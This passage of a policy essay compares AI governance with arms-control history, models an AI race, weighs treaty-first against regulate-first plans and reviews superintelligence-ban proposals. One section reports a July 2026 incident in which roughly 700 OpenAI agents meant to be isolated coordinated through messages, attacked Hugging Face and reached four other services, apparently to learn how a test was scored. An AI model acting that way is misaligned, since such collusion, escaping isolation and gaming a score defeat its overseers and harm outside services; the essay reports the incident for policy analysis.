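In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following July, negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty in less than two weeks because they left out a ban on underground nuclear tests, which they could not agree on. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

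The Cuban crisis explains the treaty's timing better than its content. Fear made both leaders want an agreement, but the treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, for example with aircraft that collected radioactive dust. The first American satellites built to detect nuclear explosions cannot have made the treaty possible, because they were launched a week after it took effect. Negotiators knew they were coming, however, and satellites often get some of the credit. Photographs from earlier spy satellites had already calmed American fears by showing that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than expected.

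American law also helped, because the federal government had controlled every American bomb and the material to make one since 1946. A president therefore needed no new statute to stop testing, but would need one to cap AI training runs.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most fallout from nuclear tests but hardly slowed the development of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its more than 1,000 tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground.

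### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and missile limits

The two superpowers cooperated more willingly on keeping nuclear weapons from other states. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought that eight more states, including Sweden, Australia and Germany, might have them by 1973, and that the cost could fall by a factor of two to five. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how this prospect led the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership.

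The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promised not to acquire any. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986, so the treaty did not stop the states that already had nuclear weapons from building more.

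The treaty was also weak at first. France and China stayed out until 1992, and several countries with weapons programmes also stayed out for many years. The essay, excerpted on the history site Bunk, likens the early treaty to a picket fence. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but the treaty is not the only cause, since American promises of protection gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own.

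The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit their own long-range missiles until 1972. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and both sides could count missile silos from space. The 1972 agreement limited launchers, which were visible to satellites, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. Both countries then fitted missiles with several warheads each.

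Later treaties went further. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994, inspectors from each country stayed around the clock at certain sites in the other. Such inspections depended on political relations. Russia halted inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026.

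Governments wanted limits because they were vulnerable to each other's weapons, feared fallout and war, and shared an interest in having fewer nuclear states. National regulation did little to make them want any of these treaties, but it gave them control over the weapons and, through nuclear material accounting, records to show inspectors.

### Biological weapons

The history of biological weapons most closely matches the sequence of national regulation followed by a binding treaty. On 25 November 1969, without waiting for other countries to do the same, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons and keep only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, opened for signature in April 1972.

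The United States gave up little when Nixon renounced biological weapons. They acted slowly, depended on the weather and might infect the army that used them, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that the American programme was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so renouncing the weapons might discourage others from starting programmes of their own. The renunciation was an executive decision and applied only to the government's own arsenal. Congress did not make it a crime for Americans to build biological weapons until 1990, fifteen years after the convention took effect.

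The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then greatly enlarged its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. As Wasil and colleagues note, it took defectors to expose the programme.

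One of those defectors, Ken Alibek, had been a deputy head of the programme. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were just hiding their work better. Nixon's restraint was real, but the Soviet Union had no way to check it, which is a problem for the idea that unilateral restraint sends a convincing signal.

Washington thought the weapon was nearly useless, while Moscow thought it was worth a huge illegal effort. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its companies' commercial secrets.

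### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each strike. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument without deciding in advance what legal form it would take, according to United Nations (2025). By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiations.

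The decision came at a review conference that ended on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to open negotiations on binding rules, but some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most states supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Mother Jones also lists Israel as an opponent.

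The parties instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding text was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The 2023 mandate had left that path just as open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Tegmark complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

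The use of AI-guided drones counts against the idea that states will accept limits once they have a technology and see its harm. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to steer the last 500 metres to a target. It also cites a UN finding that drones, some of them semi-autonomous, caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, though that figure does not separate harm caused by autonomy from harm that any armed drone would cause. The war in Ukraine has made these weapons more attractive to the armies that have them, while many of the states asking for a ban have few or none.

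National rules have not changed this. Since 2012, Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A policy like this does not push the United States towards a treaty, because the government can say it already acts responsibly while remaining free to change the rules.

The supporters could leave the consensus forum, as the supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did. Both groups got binding treaties, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

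### When holders accepted limits

| Case | Comparable power | Military value of what holders gave up | Could rivals observe it? | Wish to keep others out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No, an American monopoly | Very high | Only with inspectors Stalin would not admit | Strong in Washington | No treaty |
| Test ban, 1963 | Each could devastate the other | Low, since underground tests continued | Yes, from outside | Some | Treaty, largely kept |
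| NPT, 1968 | Each could devastate the other | None | Inspectors checked civilian sites elsewhere | Strong | Treaty; holders' arsenals grew |
| Missile limits, 1972 | Roughly equal | Moderate | Yes, by satellite | Little | Limits on launchers only |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Nuclear weapons deterred both | Low in Washington, high in Moscow | No | Some | Treaty, secretly broken |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Uneven and changing | High and rising | Hard, because autonomy is mostly software | Little sign of it | More talks |

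Six cases are too few to show which condition mattered most, and none involved rival powers giving up a weapon that both considered decisive. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) survey governance methods more widely and similarly find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They see strong precedent for only one approach among states, a non-proliferation treaty combined with shared rules on use.

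### Parity and the fear of a decisive lead

Nuclear parity did not require equal numbers of warheads. In 1962 the United States had several times as many as the Soviet Union, but each could destroy the other's cities, and beyond that point more warheads added little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI levels off. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises continuously as systems improve. A government would therefore find it hard to say when it had enough AI to be secure.

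The National Institute for Public Policy describes the United States as publicly committed to winning the AI race. A government that expects to win will see a treaty as giving up its lead, as many American officials did in 1946. The country that is behind may see the same treaty as an attempt to keep it behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan this way. Boudreaux and colleagues also think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Amodei's proposed coalition without China has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan.

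The worst case is that one state gets so far ahead that it can disarm its rivals or keep its lead permanently. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this seriously and doubt that the winner would show as much restraint as the United States did with its early nuclear monopoly. But the political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI would not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. If he is right, a nuclear state that lost the AI race could still deter an attack and would have less to fear from accepting limits.

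A lead might also be brief. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Ord expects important ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory with equally strict security, which would keep rival teams close behind.

Rivals might create mutual vulnerability on purpose. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz also discusses, suggest that states could deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The threat would work only if a state noticed its rival's project in time and the rival did not go to war over an attack on a data centre.

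Parity makes a fair bargain easier to find, but it could also make the years before the bargain riskier. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous because each has more reason to hurry.

### Whether an uncontrollable system is worth having

Advanced AI has great military value, so states are unlikely to give it up as Nixon gave up biological weapons. They may accept limits on particular uses they don't want anyway. In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Neither leader wanted to give AI that authority, but they had no way to verify each other's compliance. Any understanding on military AI between Presidents Trump and Xi would face the same verification problem.

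Tegmark responds to the worry about a decisive lead by arguing that a system its makers cannot control benefits no one. If he is right, the most dangerous systems would resemble a weapon that infects the army using it. An example with invented numbers shows how likely a government must think loss of control is before this argument persuades it.

Suppose that two equal rivals can race or hold back, and that the winner controls its system with probability *p*. If it does, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If it does not, both lose 100. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the 10s cancel out. These are the home state's expected results:

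| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Home state holds back** | 0 | −10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) |
| **Home state races** | 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) | −100(1 − *p*) |

If the rival holds back, a government gains from racing only when 10*p* is more than 100(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above about 91%. A government that puts *p* at 95% expects 4.5 from racing alone, so it will race whatever its rival does. The governments negotiating the treaty then face a prisoner's dilemma.

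At 80%, racing alone gives −12, and the government prefers that both hold back. But if it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing (−20) than by holding back (−28). Doubt about control therefore leads each government to hold back only if it can be confident that the other is doing so, which makes verification more valuable.

Tegmark's stronger claim, that restraint is the better choice whatever others do, also depends on the assumption that competition makes developers less careful. Nobody knows the actual probabilities, but if *p* were 80% with one developer and below 72% with two competing, standing aside would be better even if the rival went ahead. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argues in the Perry World House collection that rapid development is already driving companies to cut corners, which would support this assumption.

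The example also shows why one worried government is not enough. If Washington puts *p* at 80% and Beijing at 95%, or the reverse, the less worried government will race and the other will probably follow. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in this way about biological weapons, and the convention hid their disagreement for almost twenty years.

### What rivals can observe

The successful arms treaties limited the weapons and activities that the parties could observe. An AI treaty would probably limit large data centres and training runs, while research into better algorithms would continue out of sight, much as nuclear testing moved underground after 1963. Such a treaty could still be useful, but it might not cover the most dangerous part of AI development.

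Inspecting software can also destroy its value. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once the other side knows about it, whereas shells are just as useful after they have been counted. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the general problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, because an inspection that reveals enough to reassure one state may endanger the state being inspected.

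Emery-Xu and colleagues say that great powers have never accepted monitoring as invasive as the International Atomic Energy Agency's in smaller states. START I weakens this point because both superpowers admitted resident inspectors, though they did so after decades of less intrusive agreements and for a limited number of large objects. In an earlier paper that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker argued that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance.

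### Keeping others out

The United States and China may find it easiest to agree that terrorists and smaller states should not have the most dangerous systems. That would repeat the bargain of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, with two privileged states instead of five. Hatz describes several proposals of this kind, including Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict chip supplies to outsiders.

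One obstacle is that anyone can copy a released AI model, and nuclear technology has no real equivalent. The other is that the superpowers now cooperate less on proliferation. A Quincy Institute brief finds that nuclear cooperation has broken down in recent years, but argues that the United States, Russia and China would all still benefit from reviving it.

Even a successful bargain would cover only some of the danger. It could keep a terrorist group from getting help with a biological weapon, but it would do nothing about a loss of control inside an American or Chinese laboratory, because the leading developers would be the ones allowed to continue.

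### Warnings about the nuclear analogy

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cautions against simple comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI, whether they stress the similarities or the differences. She calls it too simple to say, as people who stress the differences often do, that Hiroshima shocked the world into controlling nuclear weapons and that AI has had no such moment. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the weapons from spreading.

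She also argues that nuclear technology, like AI, came with no clear line between safe and dangerous uses. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where to draw that line, and states settled it through long political and technical negotiations. They adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. AI negotiators should therefore expect to argue over definitions, but the lack of a natural dividing line need not stop them.

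Other critics think AI and nuclear technology differ too much. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy depends on well-defined techniques and on specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world. Private companies develop most AI, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Horowitz and Kahn worry that the nuclear comparison distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

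Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are unlike. Negotiators can learn from the Baruch Plan not to propose terms that lock in one side's lead, whether or not chips resemble uranium. Old proposals can also give governments more options. Emery-Xu and colleagues want governments to reconsider an international monopoly on the most dangerous AI work, along the lines of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, because one shared project would need less intrusive monitoring than many national ones. They accept that states would give up some sovereignty.

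Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the early nuclear years happened only once, and that a single shock might have changed the outcome, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945. They therefore advise paying more attention to how officials formed their beliefs and handled information than to the outcome. In 1946, for example, many American officials were sure that the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb, but it took three years.

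## Regulating first or agreeing first: the question of time

Regulating first takes years, and people who want a treaty first think the world may not have that long. If a company builds a system that nobody can control while governments are still bringing their laws into line, the eventual treaty will be useless. People who would rather regulate first reply that a hurried treaty would contain bad rules that few governments could carry out. Past treaties give some idea of how long the process takes, but it is much harder to predict when dangerous systems will arrive.

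### Why some want a treaty first

The most detailed treaty-first plan comes from MIRI, the American research group that wants to ban superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

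The first argument for this plan is that competition keeps national rules weak. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. PauseAI also doubts that a country would stop alone for long. Some evidence suggests that competition weakens laws too. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British think tank Chatham House, notes that France and Germany cited competitiveness when they lobbied to weaken the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Europe and three American states have since added duties for frontier developers anyway, but none limits what a developer may train.

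The second argument is that the harm would cross borders. In a June 2026 article in the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international ban on superintelligence. He argues that superintelligence could overpower any government's security forces, so a country that bans it at home is still in danger from developers in other countries.

The third argument is that a treaty made after a dangerous system exists would come too late. Before anyone has trained such a system, governments mainly have to control training, which takes thousands of chips. After that, they also have to control who runs the system, and running it takes far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues expect this to require much more invasive monitoring. They add that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so governments cannot wait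 until just before that run to agree on a treaty.

Monitoring also gets harder while governments wait. Miotti points out that the best chips come from very few suppliers and that the data centres using them are visible by satellite. He warns that within a few years, building superintelligence could take so few resources that nobody could monitor it. Progress may also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of normal progress. A treaty can plan for a steady decline in the computing needed, but a jump like that could make its thresholds obsolete almost immediately.

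The treaty-first case depends mostly on this third argument, that the opportunity to agree a treaty is shrinking. Many people who want to regulate first also accept that competition weakens national rules and that harm crosses borders, but those are reasons to want a treaty eventually, not necessarily before national laws have converged.

### Why others would regulate first

One reply is that states will not sign a treaty they cannot carry out. MIRI's plan would have governments register every cluster of 10,000 or more H100-equivalent chips on the first day, those of 1,000 within ten days and those of 100 within 100 days. No major government has a register of this kind, so one that signed now would risk breaking the treaty within a fortnight. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. Governments would also have to check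 on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do the banned research.

This is a good reason to give governments time to prepare, but not necessarily to delay signing. Many countries built their nuclear accounting systems because a safeguards agreement required them to. Still, preparing after signature uses up some of the time that signing early was supposed to save.

Another reply is that an early treaty may lock in the wrong rules. Campaigners circulated a draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would limit the computing power used to train models. Since then, developers have learned to get much better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and a cap on training does not cover that computation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could undermine their plan too.

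The draft agreement lets a technical body change the thresholds and requires a review conference every three years. But the council that governs the agreement, initially the United States and China, can veto those changes, so either country could keep a limit that proved too strict. The draft also makes leaving hard, because one defector could endanger everyone. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. These exit terms will deter any government that suspects the rules are wrong from joining.

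Some critics reject the premise that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, calls such fears unrealistic and points out that an AI system able to help design a deadly virus might also help design the vaccine. It recommends government standards and independent experts who can test and approve the more powerful systems. Someone who holds this view would see little risk in waiting and potentially great harm in a ban.

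### How long treaties have taken

| Subject | Starting point | Treaty text | Interval | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | First national ban on CFC sprays, January 1978 | September 1987 | About 9½ years | 1989 |
| Foreign bribery | American law, December 1977 | Late 1997 | About 20 years | 1999 |
| Biological weapons | American renunciation, November 1969 | April 1972 | 2 years 5 months | 1975 |
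| Notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | 5 months | October 1986 |
| Pandemics | Leaders' joint proposal, March 2021 | May 2025 | 4 years 2 months | Needs an annex and 60 ratifications |

The starting points are not equivalent, since three are national measures, one is an accident and one is a proposal for a treaty. Choosing others would change the times considerably. The Montreal Protocol took 28 months counted from the discovery of the ozone hole, and the bribery convention took nine years counted from when Congress told the president to seek an agreement. For much of the long wait after a first national law, other governments were not yet willing to agree, so better drafting would not have shortened it much.

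The table also includes only subjects on which governments eventually adopted a binding text. Talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than twelve years without producing one, and four years of talks on cloning ended in a non-binding declaration. The average of the five intervals would therefore be far too optimistic an estimate for the next treaty.

The pandemic agreement is the most recent case, and in some ways the most discouraging. More than 7 million people died of COVID-19 on official figures, and every government had reason to fear another pandemic. Negotiators still missed their first deadline, in May 2024. When the World Health Assembly adopted the agreement a year later, it left the hardest question to an annex: what benefits, such as vaccines, countries should get for sharing samples of a dangerous virus. The agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt that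 annex. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the text either omits important points, including fair access to vaccines and steady funding, or makes them non-binding. Governments had agreed that they needed a treaty before they agreed on what it should require.

### What the forecasts imply

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks the risk could rise sharply once AI can do AI research by itself, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

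Some of these people are predicting different events. The institute's definition is demanding, because it requires AI to outperform the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. It has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

A simple formula shows what each date would mean for a treaty. Suppose that the dangerous system has the same chance of arriving each year, and that it is as likely as not to arrive within *M* years. If the treaty takes *T* years, then

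chance that the treaty comes first = 0.5^(*T*/*M*)

The table applies this to a process that starts at the end of 2026 and takes as long as each of the earlier cases.

| Time to a treaty text | Median arrival 2028 | Median arrival 2033 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months, as after Chernobyl | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| 2 years 5 months, as with biological weapons | 43% | 79% | 93% |
| 4 years 2 months, as with pandemics | 24% | 66% | 89% |
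| 9½ years, as with ozone | 4% | 39% | 76% |
| 20 years, as with bribery | Under 1% | 14% | 56% |

If Coxon is right, there is almost no time for national laws to converge. A treaty would probably have to follow a shock within months, so negotiators would need a text and a way to check compliance ready beforehand. If the median forecast is 2033, a process as long as the ozone treaty's would more likely than not finish too late, so governments would have to start drafting while they were still regulating at home. If the median is 2050, they could regulate first and would probably write better rules, but a process of that length would still have about a one in four chance of finishing too late.

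A government that gave equal weight to the three dates would put the chance of success at about 40% for an ozone-like process and 72% for one as fast as the biological weapons treaty. Shortening the process therefore helps a lot even if a government is unsure about the date. These figures are generous because a text is not yet a working treaty. The biological weapons convention took almost three more years to enter into force, and even then it had no inspectors.

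### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That summer, experts drafted two conventions in Vienna in about four weeks, and the IAEA's members adopted both in September. The drafters could work quickly because the agency had already published voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985.

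The first convention requires a state to notify other countries promptly if an accident may send a significant amount of radiation across their borders. The second sets out how countries ask for help and offer it. Neither regulates how a country designs or runs its reactors, and the duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons.

Governments took eight years to adopt a treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, each party must have laws on nuclear safety and a regulator that is separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Parties report on their progress at regular meetings, where the others can question them. The treaty has no inspectors of its own and no penalties.

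The 1986 conventions are evidence against the claim that national rules must converge first, because countries with very different approaches to reactor safety agreed to the conventions within months. The 1994 convention is better evidence for regulating first, because on the harder subject of reactor safety itself, governments relied on national regulators and mainly asked each other to have good ones.

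After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment with stronger design requirements. The parties could not agree on it, and in 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

After an AI accident, the easiest treaty to agree on would probably be one like the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The EU, California and New York already require developers to report serious incidents, so their governments would have reports to share. But a notification treaty would not stop anyone from building another dangerous system.

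### When a crisis leads to new rules

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding rules on frontier AI are nearly impossible under current conditions. The United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept outsiders examining its models and training. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to change this only if governments have prepared for one, and they look at three earlier crises to see what preparation achieves.

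The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 is their main success. All the large economies faced failing banks at once, regulators understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks across countries, and bank supervisors agreed on the stricter Basel III capital rules. Poorer countries had little say in the result.

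Their second case is WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In one day in May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it disrupted over a third of England's hospital trusts. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little new international governance followed because no international body had the authority to act. COVID-19 is their example of failure. Governments argued over where the virus came from, treated scientific advice as partisan and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

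The study uses these cases to identify four conditions under which a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules. People must agree on what went wrong, the crisis must harm all the major powers alike, technical experts must have authority on the subject, and suitable institutions must already exist. The conditions are plausible, but the study does not test them on any cases beyond the three it drew them from. The most successful case also produced no treaty. It led to Basel III, which, like the earlier Basel rules, consists of recommendations that become binding through national law. A crisis that met all four conditions might therefore produce more soft law rather than a treaty.

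The study's main advice is to prepare treaty texts before a crisis. The United States led the drafting of a Montreal Protocol amendment on HFCs, coolants that warm the climate, years before enough governments were ready to accept it in Kigali in 2016. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest settling a draft's scope and main duties in advance and dividing it into parts, so that negotiators can choose those that fit the crisis. A banking collapse and an AI-designed virus would need quite different rules. Drafters should also rely on existing enforcement bodies where they can.

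Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan if the first serious loss of control might be irreversible. In September 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in Westminster that there was a serious chance of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, according to the Turkish news site Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. He thought such a disaster was the best realistic outcome if governments did not regulate, and the worse one was that humanity would permanently lose control.

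### Whether the attack on Hugging Face was such a crisis

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The following month, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Common Dreams reports that nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. The agents also got into four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

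The attack affected politics quickly. MeriTalk reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited it, along with incidents at Anthropic and Meta, as a reason for his bill to ban superintelligence. Mynet says it also made legislators in the United States and Britain more aware of the danger. But public alarm peaked two months later, when Coxon resigned and wrote that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His post had 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. The attack may have made people readier to believe him, though the effects of the two events are hard to separate.

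The table compares the attack with the study's three cases. The Hugging Face entries are judgements based on evidence up to December 2026.

| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what went wrong | Yes | Yes, a known software flaw | No | Mostly |
| Similar harm to the major powers | Yes | Widespread but uneven | Widespread, but governments blamed each other | No |
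| Experts with accepted authority | Yes | Yes | Politicised | Yes, on cybersecurity |
| Institutions able to respond | Yes | National ones only | Too weak | National ones only |

The closest match to the attack on Hugging Face is WannaCry, which led to reforms in one country and very little between countries. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and did China no obvious harm. Beijing could regard it as an American company's mistake, whereas fallout from Chernobyl landed on Soviet citizens as well as neighbouring countries. Governments had adopted two conventions five months after Chernobyl, but in the same time after the attack on Hugging Face, the United States and China had announced only a channel for discussing AI incidents, and there was no treaty text.

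Some campaigners still see an opening. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti called the outcry over Coxon's resignation a "prime opportunity" to start work on an international ban. About a week later, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning. Later warnings could also have less effect if incidents like July's become familiar and companies fix each one.

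### Working on national law and a treaty together

Few people on either side want to finish one task before starting the other. In his June article, Miotti asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home while seeking an international agreement, and two bills from September 2026 take this approach.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their right to exist. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Pragya reports in *Bernie Sanders echoes Dario Amodei and Sam Altman on slowing down development* that Sanders separately asked Presidents Trump and Xi to discuss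 a treaty.

The British bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, would ban superintelligence, restrict the systems and resources that might lead to it, and promote an international ban, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. The American bill faces "long odds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill, but that the government rejected the approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely succeed without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK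 Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected this one to make little progress.

The bills also define superintelligence differently. The American bill covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is loose enough that lawyers could argue over whether it includes today's best models. The British bill covers a system that could seriously damage national security by overriding or disabling the human authorities. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. A developer might break the American rule years before it broke MIRI's. According to Mynet, ControlAI drafted the British bill and advised on the American one, so even closely connected campaigns have not settled on one definition. If governments began work on a treaty now, they could at least agree on a definition before several countries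 had written different ones into law.

MIRI's plan has a mixed version too. Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take immediately, such as tracking chips, paying for research on verification and training people to assess models. They also sketch a gradual path to the full agreement, which they call hypothetical rather than a recommendation:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both begin to track chips.
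2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other before very large training runs.
3. They test ways of verifying how chips are used and negotiate limits on training.
4. They put the full agreement into effect and bring in other countries.

If each of the first three stages took a year, the agreement would begin around the end of 2029. That would be too late if Coxon is right, but probably soon enough if the dangerous systems arrive in 2033 or later. The early stages need only national measures and soft law, so governments could start without a vote on a treaty. Governments could also agree on a treaty text early without having to stop alone, if its limits applied only once named rivals had joined.

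The small groups that campaign on AI would have to divide their attention to work on national regulation and a treaty at the same time, as the atomic scientists did in 1946. Governments also have to be involved in preparing the treaty. The Kigali draft was ready when it was needed because governments had proposed it and spent years discussing it informally. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise want states to agree on the main duties at the drafting stage. MIRI's text is far more detailed than anything a government has published, but no government has adopted it as a negotiating position. If a crisis came tomorrow, diplomats would have a draft but would still have to find out what their governments could accept.

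## International talks on AI and the form a first treaty could take

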